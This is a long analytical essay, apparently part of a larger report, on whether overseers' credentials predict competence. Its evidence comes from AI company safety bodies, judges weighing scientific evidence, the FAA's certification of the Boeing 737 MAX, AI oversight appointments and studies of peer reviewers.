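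### OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust

OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent of management in September 2024, when Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Together the four had a broader range of experience than any one of them, covering model training, security operations, law and running a technology company.

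The committee can delay a model's release until the company deals with its safety concerns. It gets its information largely from management, which briefs it on safety tests. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Kolter also gained the right to observe meetings of the for-profit company's board. Days later, the Associated Press asked him whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes to one, and he declined to say because its proceedings are confidential. Outsiders therefore can't judge the committee by how often, if ever, it has objected to a release.

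Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees hold no shares in the company and can elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, who helped invent a widely used method of training models on human feedback, and the heads of two global health charities. Christiano, the trust's most experienced AI researcher, left in April 2024 for a job in the US government.

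The trust's main power is over who sits on the board, and its choice of directors is the clearest recorded use of its power. It appointed Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both know how to run a technology company, but neither became known for work in AI safety. The trust is also entitled to advance notice of some major corporate decisions, and Anthropic's safety policy has provided for management to consult it on changes. A trustee who understood why a new model was dangerous could warn the directors and, in time, help to replace them, but could not personally delay its release.

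## Judges who must weigh scientific evidence

Unlike Anthropic's trustees, judges have a lot of direct power, but few of them know much science. Judges start out as lawyers, and Faigman (2025) notes in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* that only 6.6% of applicants to US law schools in 2023 had majored in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Researchers have tested judges' knowledge much more directly than they have tested that of company directors.

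### The Daubert rule

In 1993 the US Supreme Court decided *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. Under the ruling, a federal trial judge must decide whether expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Many courts had previously asked only whether other experts in the field accepted the method. The Court suggested several factors for judges to consider:

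- whether anyone can test the claim, and whether anyone has (the Court borrowed the philosopher Karl Popper's term "falsifiability", meaning that some observation could prove the claim wrong)
- whether other scientists have reviewed the work and a journal has published it
- how often the method gives a wrong answer, and whether standards control its use
- whether experts in the field generally accept it

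The *Daubert* factors for assessing whether scientific testimony is reliable are a guide, and judges can weigh them as they see fit. The 1999 ruling *Kumho Tire* extended judges' duty to screen scientific testimony to cover testimony from engineers and other experts whose work isn't strictly science. When the *Daubert* case went back to the appeals court, its judges described themselves as "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

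Judges also rely on résumés. In the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, the first question about applying Daubert is whether the expert is qualified. But judges must then examine the expert's method, which most people who appoint overseers don't do.

The error rate sounds like the easiest factor. *Up to the Courts* (Skene, 2018) retells a story from Judge Jed Rakoff, who in 2008 asked a firearms examiner for the error rate of his method. The examiner said it was zero, because "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted." Convictions can't measure his accuracy, since the juries convicted partly on his word, and a wrong match that sent an innocent person to prison would have counted as a success.

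A real error rate comes from a test where somebody else knows the answers. Suppose an examiner compares 500 pairs of shell casings that came from different guns, and wrongly declares a match for 5 of them. Her false positive rate is 5/500, or 1%. Suppose she also recognises 96% of the pairs that did come from the same gun. Police then ask her to compare a casing from a crime scene with 200 guns, one of which fired it. On average she will declare about two false matches (199 × 0.01) and 0.96 true ones, so the share of her matches that are right is

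0.96 / (0.96 + 1.99) ≈ 0.33.

So an error rate of 1% is compatible with being wrong two times out of three. A good judge would also ask how the error rate counts the pairs she couldn't decide. If she had answered "inconclusive" for 200 of the 500, her error rate on the rest would be 5/300, or 1.7%.

### What judges know about error

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) surveyed a representative sample of 400 state judges. The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% of error rate. They gave more weight to general acceptance, the factor that leaves most of the scientific judgement to other people.

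These startling figures reflect how well judges explain terms to an interviewer, which is a different task from ruling on evidence. A judge who has never thought about the phrase "error rate" might still notice that nobody has tried a method on samples with known answers. *The Hidden Daubert Factor* (Meixner and Diamond, 2014) found that judges do reason this way, and that their implicit analysis of error predicted whether they admitted the evidence. Meixner and Diamond conclude that judges put substantial effort into assessing the method itself, rather than relying only on peer review and general acceptance.

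This is a good answer to the claim that judges ignore error, but it doesn't show that they assess error correctly. By the time a judge writes a ruling, opposing lawyers and experts have usually pointed out every weakness they could find in the evidence, so some of the judge's reasoning may come from them. Most people who oversee AI don't have this help, because nobody is paid to argue against management's safety report in front of the board.

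Garrett, Gardner and colleagues (2021), in *Judges and Forensic Science Education*, asked 164 judges from 39 states who had attended courses at the National Judicial College to estimate the error rates of common forensic methods. On average the judges guessed too low for most methods. They were still much more accurate than lay people, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners, so working with a method evidently doesn't guarantee knowing its error rate.

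In a study by Garrett and colleagues, only 29.6% of the judges reported more than a week of training in forensic evidence, although they estimated that such evidence had featured in 37.4% of their cases. The researchers found no association between training and how reliable judges thought forensic methods were, but judges with more training saw themselves more as gatekeepers and reported excluding a larger share of the evidence.

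The courses may have given judges the confidence to act on doubts they already had, or judges who like excluding evidence may sign up for more courses. Excluding more evidence is an improvement only if the excluded evidence was bad, which a survey of judges' opinions can't establish.

### Judges and planted flaws

A better test is to give judges a study with a known flaw and see what they do with it. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, had judges read a description of an expert's research. Some read about a sound study and others about one with a flaw. There were three flaws, which are easiest to explain with an invented drug trial:

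- a missing control group, as when every patient gets the drug
- a confound, as when the patients who get the drug are also younger than those who don't
- possible experimenter bias, as when the doctor who rates the patients' recovery knows who took the drug

Overall, 17% of the judges said they would admit the evidence. Neither the soundness of the study nor its publication in a peer-reviewed journal made a difference. Judges this strict would exclude most good studies along with most bad ones.

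Scientific training helped judges a little. Trained judges rated the sound study higher, and the study with the confound lower, than untrained judges did. Training made no difference to how judges rated the study with no control group or the one with possible experimenter bias.

The result on the missing control group is the most worrying, because that flaw is common and easy to explain. Google's finding about its penalty on written reasoning, for example, depended partly on a comparison run. A reader who doesn't notice when such a comparison is missing will believe many false claims.

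Whether judges admitted the evidence was also related to how well they thought jurors could evaluate it, and to whether they expected cross-examination and opposing experts to expose its flaws. A judge could notice a flaw and reasonably leave it to the other side's lawyer. The judges' ratings are therefore a better measure of what they noticed than their decisions are.

### Economics training and antitrust appeals

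Antitrust law covers mergers, monopolies and price fixing, and many cases depend on a dispute between two economists with rival statistical models. In a survey of 42 antitrust economists, only 24% thought that judges usually understood the economics. *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) tested whether a two-and-a-half-week introduction to economics helps. Judges took the course at what became George Mason University's Law and Economics Center, where the teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson.

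They collected 714 decisions from 1996 to 2006 and counted a case as complex if the judge's opinion contained any of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "economic expert". That made 222 cases complex and 492 simple. Their main criterion was whether anyone appealed. They argue that the parties have their own economists, so a party that pays for an appeal probably thinks the judge made a mistake.

Parties appealed half of the complex decisions and about a quarter of the simple ones. They appealed 22.7% of the decisions by judges who had already taken the course and 35.5% of the rest. Most of this gap comes from 73 decisions by administrative judges at the Federal Trade Commission, none of whom had taken the course. Parties appealed 92% of those decisions, in this case to the Commission itself. Without them, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls to about 28%, and the gap shrinks from 13 percentage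 points to 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Baye and Wright also analysed the ordinary federal judges separately, adjusting for the type of case, the plaintiff, the region and the year. In simple cases, training was associated with an appeal rate 9.5 percentage points lower, which is statistically significant only at the looser 10% threshold. In complex cases, it was associated with a rate 8 percentage points higher, which is far from significant.

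They conclude that basic economics helps with simple cases but isn't enough for complex ones. This makes sense, but the data can't establish the claim about complex cases. Judging by the published statistics, the 95% range for those cases runs from roughly 13 points fewer appeals to 29 points more, so the course might have helped just as much there as in simple ones.

The other difficulty is selection, since judges chose to attend. Conservative judges weren't much more likely to go. Trained judges wrote 17% of the decisions by Republican appointees and 13% of those by Democratic appointees. But curious or conscientious judges may have been more likely to attend, and they might have written better opinions even without the course. The sample contains only about 31 decisions by judges who took the course later, too few for a good comparison of the same judges before and after.

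Fewer appeals could also have an explanation unrelated to accuracy. Critics accused the programme of teaching a free-market version of economics. By 1990 it had trained about 40% of federal judges, including 67 on the appeals courts. If the trial judge and the appeals judges had all taken the course, a losing party might not appeal because it would expect to hear the same reasoning again.

Baye and Wright checked two other credentials. Judges who had written more antitrust opinions faced slightly fewer appeals, but the effect was tiny and not statistically significant. This is a weak test because a large share of the judges had little or no antitrust experience, which left little variation to study. Judges with a master's degree or a doctorate had an appeal rate about 6 points lower, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

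### Practice and technical degrees in patent cases

Patent law is a better place to look for the effects of experience, because some judges hear many patent cases. A patent ends with one or more claims, which are sentences that define the invention. When the parties disagree about what a claim means, the judge decides. This step, called claim construction, often settles the case. A single court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, reviews these decisions, and for years it reinterpreted the claims from scratch.

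Schwartz (2008), in *Practice Makes Perfect?*, built a database of Federal Circuit appeals over claim construction and compared judges by how many of these appeals they had been through. He expected judges to learn from having their rulings reviewed but found no evidence that they did, and one judge he quotes had concluded that "you might as well throw darts." Other kinds of experience, such as years on the bench, didn't help either.

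Schwartz offers three explanations for why trial judges don't learn from experience. Patent claims may have no single right meaning, the judges may be unable or unwilling to learn the task, or the Federal Circuit may be a bad teacher. The last is easy to believe, because the principles the Federal Circuit tells judges to follow often conflict. Skene's example of someone who does learn from experience is a car mechanic. If she replaces the fuel pump when the fault is elsewhere, the car won't start and she knows at once. Judges get no feedback on most of their rulings and may wait years for feedback on the rest. People who approve AI models for release are in much the same position.

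The International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports, has its own administrative judges, whom lawyers widely regard as patent experts. In *Courting specialization*, Schwartz found no evidence that these judges were more accurate at claim construction than ordinary federal judges.

A technical degree does no better as a measure of competence, though the evidence is much thinner. Michael Schuster found 28 judges with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering among 617, according to a summary of his working paper on the patent law blog Written Description (2011). Only 8 of the 28 had relevant rulings, 19 in all, and the Federal Circuit reversed these no less often than other judges' rulings. If the true reversal rate were 30%, chance alone could produce anything from about 10% to 50% in a sample that small, so a degree that cut errors by a third would probably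 have gone unnoticed.

According to Baye and Wright, Moore (2001), in *Are District Court Judges Equipped to Resolve Patent Cases?*, found that Federal Circuit judges with and without technical backgrounds had similar reversal rates. Miller and Curry, in *Expertise, Experience, and Ideology on Specialized Courts*, studied the same court's decisions from 1997 to 2007 on whether inventions were too obvious to patent. They found that political ideology influenced judges' votes more if the judges had expertise before joining the court, while experience gained on the court had no such effect. Perhaps experts find it easier to construct a good argument for what they already wanted to do. An AI company should consider this risk when it appoints a director with strong technical views.

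In 2011 Congress set up a ten-year pilot programme to build expertise by steering more patent cases to fourteen selected courts, as Semet explains in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation*. Kim reports in *The Innovation Consequences of Judicial Efficiency* that companies in counties covered by the programme increased their patent-based innovation by 6.1% to 6.9% relative to companies elsewhere. Part of the increase came from new research spending, and part came from companies patenting what they had previously kept secret.

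The result suggests that companies valued the programme, though they may have valued speed more than accuracy. Kesan and Ball (2011), in *Judicial Experience and the Efficiency and Accuracy of Patent Adjudication*, rightly treat speed and accuracy as separate questions, since an experienced judge may decide cases faster without deciding them more accurately.

### What a reversal measures

Most of the patent studies treat a reversal as a sign that the trial judge got it wrong. Reversals are easy to study because courts publish them, but they have serious problems as a measure of competence.

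Appeals courts see only the cases that somebody appeals. Most lawsuits settle, and those that don't are often close calls where a good judge could have gone either way. The decision to appeal also depends on how much money is at stake. Imagine two judges who each decide 100 cases:

| | Careful judge | Careless judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 5 | 15 |
| Appeals | 10 | 60 |
| Reversals | 5 | 15 |
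| Reversals per appeal | 50% | 25% |

Suppose the more careful of two judges explains decisions so well that losing parties rarely appeal unless they have a real case. The appeals court corrects every mistake by either judge, yet the careful judge has twice as many reversals per appeal as the other. Counting reversals per decision would fix the comparison here, but only because every mistake led to an appeal.

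A reversal also means only that a higher court disagreed, and the higher court may be wrong. How often it disagrees depends partly on the rules of review. Schwartz's *Pre-Markman Reversal Rates* puts the Federal Circuit's reversal rate for claim construction at between 20% and 45%, under a rule that let it ignore the trial judge's view. For Daubert rulings, appeals courts must defer to the trial judge unless the judge abused their discretion, so a judge who misunderstands error rates can still never be reversed.

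Reversal rates can also depend on how researchers design their studies. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) discusses this effect, focusing mainly on the Federal Circuit.

Few cases are left in Baye and Wright's study after all this filtering. Parties appealed only 22 decisions by judges who had taken the economics course, and higher courts reversed 3 of them. That reversal rate of 13.6% looks much better than the 23.7% for untrained judges, but two more reversals would have nearly erased the difference.

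### A course, a degree or practice

Of the three credentials, a short course has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence is weak. Judges with scientific training were better at spotting only one of three planted flaws, and judges who had taken an economics course had fewer appeals in simple cases. There is almost no evidence on whether science degrees help, so it would be wrong to say that they don't. Repeated practice has been studied more, in both antitrust and patent law, and has not been shown to help. That fits the near-zero correlation between experience and performance in ordinary jobs, although the court studies measure performance too poorly to rule out a modest benefit.

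A course may do better because it is recent and covers what the judge will need. Judges Kara Stoll and William Bryson of the Federal Circuit regularly hear technical patent cases. At a conference in May 2025, according to Patent Progress (2025), Stoll told patent lawyers, "It's been a long time since I got my degree", and asked them to teach the judges. Bryson said that people like him were "experts in no fields."

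Researchers could settle much of this by offering a course to randomly chosen judges, then testing whether they spot more of the flaws planted in a set of studies than judges who weren't offered the course. The experiment would cost very little compared with a single large antitrust case.

### Borrowing expertise

Faigman thinks judges are "deeply unlikely" to be trained properly in science, but courts have other ways to get the knowledge. A federal judge can appoint an expert who works for the court rather than for either side, or a technical adviser who teaches the judge about the subject but doesn't testify.

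Judges rarely do either. In Baye and Wright's 714 antitrust decisions, no judge used a court-appointed expert. Faigman attributes this to judges' attachment to the adversarial system, in which each side presents its own case and attacks the other's. As a compromise, he proposes that independent scientists peer-review the reports by each side's experts.

Faigman has tried this through JuriLytics, a company he co-founded that sold such reviews to lawyers and courts. In one Mississippi case, it gave the trial judge two independent reviews of each side's reports on auditing standards, and two more on causation and damages. But many lawyers wanted reviews that supported their own side, and several judges were reluctant to hire a for-profit company. JuriLytics closed in 2020. Company directors who want an independent opinion on an AI safety report should expect similar resistance from management.

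A judge who can't assess the science will probably choose the outside expert by résumé. Getting two reviews of each report helps, because if the reviewers disagree, the judge at least learns that the question is hard.

Some European courts appoint technical experts as judges. According to *Judging Patents*, Switzerland relies mainly on part-time technical judges who also work as patent attorneys and who join panels and are paid case by case. The Unified Patent Court, which opened in 2023 and covers much of the EU, also uses technically qualified judges. These judges hear all the evidence, can ask follow-up questions that a generalist wouldn't think of, and vote on the decision. The legally trained judges on the panel don't need an engineering degree.

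The drawback is that the parties can't cross-examine a judge about what he or she privately tells the rest of the panel. A working patent attorney may also have clients with an interest in the result. Case-by-case appointment makes such conflicts easier to manage, because the court can check for them one dispute at a time.

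## Technical knowledge among regulators and public officials

Courts mostly bring in technical knowledge one case at a time, but a regulator can keep specialists on its staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve new aircraft designs, employs engineers and test pilots. It certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

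The most detailed account of the certification is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and it is harsh on Boeing and the FAA. But it draws on internal emails and test records, and other official inquiries support many of its findings.

### What Boeing didn't tell the FAA

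The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. In both crashes, that sensor gave false readings. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it. Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, with at least two sensors and an easy way for pilots to override it.

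In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing employees cited the test repeatedly in internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but nobody told the FAA, because no rule required them to.

In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. They recorded in their minutes that emphasising a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". The committee concedes that the description was technically accurate and that Boeing gave the FAA some information about MCAS. But none of the 88 issue papers written on particular features of the plane during certification dealt specifically with MCAS.

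On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a much more powerful version of MCAS, which worked at lower speeds and could move the stabiliser, a surface on the tail that tilts the plane, by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee couldn't establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

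Some people at the FAA did know:

| FAA office | Its job on the 737 MAX | Did it know about the redesign before the first crash? |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Pilot training requirements | No |
| Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office | Oversight of Boeing's certification work | No |
| Seattle Aircraft Certification Office | Certification test flights | Yes, but it didn't tell the other offices |

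### What the FAA delegated to Boeing

The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules. Boeing appointed and paid about 1,500 of these representatives. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, counted 24 engineers in the FAA office that oversaw them, or one for every 62 representatives. Only six of the engineers were senior. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing programme, some of whom were new to the work.

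In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA had originally kept control of two safety assessments that covered MCAS, but in December 2016 it delegated approval of the first to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the second because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the plane in March 2017.

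Boeing's own engineers noticed the weaknesses. In December 2015 one of the representatives asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The following June, another employee asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The representatives didn't pass these concerns to the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived undue pressure.

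Boeing's chief project engineer for the MAX approved the design without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Few people would have had a better résumé for that decision.

### Where managers overruled specialists

The clearest case of managers overruling the FAA's own experts on the MAX concerned the plane's rudder cable, not MCAS. In 1989 fragments from an exploding engine disabled the controls of a DC-10, and 112 people died. FAA rules therefore require designers to minimise this danger, and in 2016 at least six specialists rejected Boeing's case that the MAX's rudder cable complied. An expert panel and a review board agreed with them. FAA managers certified the design against the advice of at least 18 officials, 13 of them technical experts.

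Something similar happened with the Boeing 787. In February 2019, FAA specialists rejected Boeing's plan to remove copper foil that protected the wings from lightning. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision within a week. By then Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil.

Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, and specialists can be too cautious. The committee's account describes no later engine fragment or lightning strike that proved these specialists right. But events did prove a specialist right in an earlier dispute over the 787's lithium batteries. According to a former FAA engineer, a colleague had proposed enclosing the batteries in steel, but managers left the decision to Boeing, which decided against it. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the planes and required a steel container.

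In the FAA's 2020 survey of its safety staff, one employee wrote that managers were "making decisions that they don't have a clue about". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to. If the complaint is fair, it supports putting technical people in charge. But the managers in the rudder case already had the specialists' arguments. An agency head with no engineering background could still have required anyone overruling 18 officials to answer their objections in writing.

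### The decision to keep flying

In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes, assuming a fleet of 4,800 planes and a lifetime of 30 years. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, expected by July 2019. The committee calls this decision gambling with the public's safety.

On the FAA's own numbers, the gamble looked small. If all 4,800 planes fly for 30 years, 15 crashes amount to one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. The MAX fleet was still small, with 387 planes by March, so it would have done roughly 215 plane-years of flying before July. The expected number of crashes in that time was

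215 / 9,600 ≈ 0.02.

That is about a 2% chance of another crash. The figure is rough because the FAA's estimate also depended on how fast the fleet would grow.

But it rested on an assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly when MCAS activated by mistake. If one in four failed, the expected number of crashes would be 25 times higher, at about 0.56, and the chance of at least one would be 43%. Boeing's simulator test, which the FAA had never seen, was a good reason to doubt the assumption. So was Lion Air's experience. Two crews had flown the plane with the faulty sensor. One crashed, and the other recovered after a third pilot in the cockpit told them which switches to use. Asking how that record fits with a failure rate of one in 100 doesn't require an engineering degree.

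The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, had spent ten years as an engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which later merged with Boeing, then more than two decades at the FAA and four years at a trade association that represents Boeing. He rejoined the FAA after it had certified the MAX, so he had no part in that decision. But he told House staff that he was not familiar with the details of the crash estimate and did not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the two crashes. In February 2019, less than a month before the second crash, he and his colleagues described the first to two committee chairs as a "one-off".

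### How much of the failure was a lack of expertise

In *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021), the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first 737 MAX crash. The inspector general also doubted that the agency's oversight could reliably spot future high-risk problems at Boeing.

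The main problem was that the FAA's engineers lacked information, not the ability to understand it. The international panel believed that if the engineers had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper on it, which would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose. This is a judgement about what might have happened, but it came from technical specialists who had studied the case.

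Expertise still mattered, because better engineers might have asked for the information Boeing left out. The FAA knew that MCAS existed, and an experienced specialist could have asked how many sensors it used. The panel suspected that the overseeing engineers lacked the insight to assess the plane because they had been so little involved in the work. If so, delegation had reduced the FAA's competence as well as its information. An AI regulator that relies on developers' own tests could lose its expertise in the same way.

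Some of the FAA's failures did not come from a lack of information or skill, so more engineers would not have fixed them. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reaction times when the FAA was recertifying the plane. They also reported that senior FAA leaders may have obstructed the inspector general's review.

### Do educated politicians govern better?

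Like Enron, the FAA is a single case that investigators chose because it had failed. Studies of politicians cover many more people but test a much cruder credential. *What Good Is a College Degree?* (Carnes and Lupu, 2016) compared politicians with and without degrees in three settings where chance helped decide who governed or whom auditors examined: unplanned changes of national leader, close elections to the US Congress, and random audits of Brazilian municipalities. Politicians with degrees performed about the same as the others or worse. Countries led by graduates were no more prosperous, graduates in Congress passed no more bills, and graduates in the Brazilian municipalities were no less likely to be corrupt.

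*Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2011) found that economies grew faster under more educated leaders. The study covered more than 1,000 national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and used deaths and illnesses in office to separate a leader's effect from the country's circumstances. Few leaders die in office, so results from this method can depend heavily on a small number of cases and on how researchers measure education. *The Local Political Economy Effects of School Construction in Indonesia* (Martinez-Bravo, 2017) found that a school-building programme in the 1970s led to better-educated village heads and more public services. But the programme also educated voters, who may have demanded more services.

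Evidence from close elections can hide a real benefit of education, because a candidate without a degree who ties with a graduate probably has some other strength, such as experience or charm. The evidence is still a fair guide for choosing between two candidates who seem equally good overall, and it gives little reason to prefer the graduate.

None of these studies examined whether a politician's degree was relevant to the job. They are evidence against treating a degree as a general sign of quality, but they can't show whether the head of an AI agency should understand how developers train models.

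### Experience and time at the patent office

Patent examiners' work is closer to that of a regulator's staff. An examiner decides whether an invention is new enough to deserve a patent, partly by searching for similar earlier inventions. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that more experienced examiners cited fewer earlier inventions and granted more patents. Experienced examiners may be careless, or they may have learned not to raise pointless objections. Since a grant may be correct, the number of patents an examiner grants is a poor measure of competence.

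Frakes and Wasserman (2017) offer another explanation in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* The US patent office gives examiners less time per application each time it promotes them. They found that examiners granted more patents after these promotions, and that the extra patents seemed to be of below-average quality. An agency can lose the benefit of hiring experienced people by giving them too little time to use their experience. The two technical staff for each Boeing programme may also have had too little time.

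### Who leads public oversight of AI

In October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Clayton is a lawyer and former SEC chair (Combs, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, 2026). He also has an undergraduate engineering degree from the 1980s, but this is little evidence that he could judge a test of an AI model.

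The other members Fortune names are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. All four hold law degrees. Michael was an executive at Uber and Kupor a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so they know the technology business, but neither is known for AI research.

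There is a reasonable case for Clayton, who used to run the SEC. The head of the SEC depends on accountants and economists, and has to deal with companies that would rather not disclose bad news. The head of an agency needs to know what powers it has, which specialists to trust and when a company's answer is incomplete. Clayton has had practice at all of this, though having held the job is only indirect evidence that he is good at it. The case against him is that he may have no way to judge who is right when specialists disagree about a model, and that he also has another very large job.

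His staff will need the knowledge he lacks, because they have to design tests, read training records and notice what a developer has left out. Kupor's presence could help, because his office influences government hiring. The task force's aims may cause more trouble than its members' degrees. Trump wants it both to keep America ahead in AI and to protect the public, and it reports to him and his chief of staff. Many FAA employees thought their leaders cared too much about what industry wanted, and a task force with both aims could come under the same pressure.

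Britain began by hiring technical staff. Its AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, recruits researchers to test advanced models. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Researchers like him often come from the companies whose models they test, so they can have the same conflicts of interest as AI experts on boards. The institute's first chair, Ian Hogarth, had invested in AI companies and agreed to sell his stakes in those building the most general models.

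The government set the institute up as a research body, not a regulator. Its researchers may well recognise a dangerous model, but they started out with no legal power to stop its release. The FAA, by contrast, had the power to keep the 737 MAX on the ground, but its engineers didn't know enough about MCAS to ask for that.

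## Expert and lay reviewers of technical claims

Unlike the FAA's engineers, reviewers for scientific journals have the whole document in front of them and only have to find what is wrong with it. Researchers have tested these reviewers by planting errors in papers and counting how many they report.

### Planted errors in medical papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998) took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Nobody spotted more than five, and 16% didn't spot any. Neither hiding the names of the paper's authors nor making reviewers sign their reports made any difference to the number of weaknesses they noticed.

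Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a leading medical journal. They sent the reviewers the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors in its methods. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

The error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, where the procedure for assigning patients to treatments isn't truly random. It is one of the best-known faults a medical trial can have, yet fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't recommend rejecting a paper noticed it, compared with more than 60% of those who recommended rejection.

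Schroter and colleagues also randomly assigned some reviewers to a training session or a self-taught course, and neither had more than a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies of training for reviewers and concluded that it may slightly improve their ability to detect errors. These results are less encouraging about short courses than the evidence on judges, who had much more to learn.

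Did some reviewers really do better than others, or were they just lucky? According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, the number of major errors found in the first paper had a standard deviation of 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 29% chance of noticing each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of no more than

√(9 × 0.29 × 0.71) ≈ 1.4.

The reviewers' performance therefore differed, although part of the difference may be due to how much time each had that week. This matters because résumé credentials can predict performance only if people differ in it for some reason other than luck.

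Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, but extra reviewers help less when they share the same blind spots, because they mostly find the same errors again. If each reviewer notices 30% of the errors and all errors are equally hard to notice, three reviewers should find 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. But suppose a paper has nine errors, and each reviewer has a 70% chance of noticing each of three easy ones and a 10% chance of noticing each of six hard ones. The average reviewer still finds 2.7 errors, or 30%, but three reviewers together find only about 4.5, or half. A committee of overseers who all trained in the same field may have this problem too.

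### Which reviewers write good reviews

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, tested whether an editor could pick good reviewers from a résumé. They used an emergency medicine journal whose editors had rated every review from 1 to 5 for more than fifteen years. They compared 306 reviewers' survey answers about their backgrounds with the ratings of 2,856 reviews those reviewers had written over four years.

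Neither academic rank, nor training in how to appraise research, nor having led a grant-funded research project predicted better reviews. Reviewers who worked in university-run hospitals did somewhat better. Formally assessing grant applications and sitting on a journal's editorial board were also linked to somewhat better reviews, but each in only one of the two comparisons. Members of research ethics boards seemed to write slightly worse reviews, for no obvious reason.

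All of this information together predicted review quality barely better than chance. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable review, the researchers' full model would pick the acceptable one 52% of the time. That figure looks too low. Judging by how much more often reviewers at university hospitals wrote acceptable reviews, knowing whether a reviewer worked at one should give about 59% by itself. But an editor relying on a method with 59% accuracy would still choose badly very often.

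Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of how reviewers' backgrounds relate to the quality of their reviews. In Stossel's study, high-ranking reviewers with a reputation as leaders in their field wrote the smallest share of good reviews and refused the most requests. In Black's study at the BMJ, younger reviewers and those trained in epidemiology or statistics did better, but age and training together explained just 2% of the variation in quality. This is equivalent to a small correlation of about 0.14, though that is twice the figure for years of experience in ordinary jobs.

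The exception is a study by Evans of 201 reviewers. Reviewers who were under 40, worked at a top university, knew the editor personally and didn't know who had written the paper had an 87% chance of producing a good review, compared with 7% for reviewers with none of these characteristics. But only 4% of the reviewers, about eight people, had all four. Knowing the editor also isn't really a credential. Editors may have rated their acquaintances generously, or known from past work who was good.

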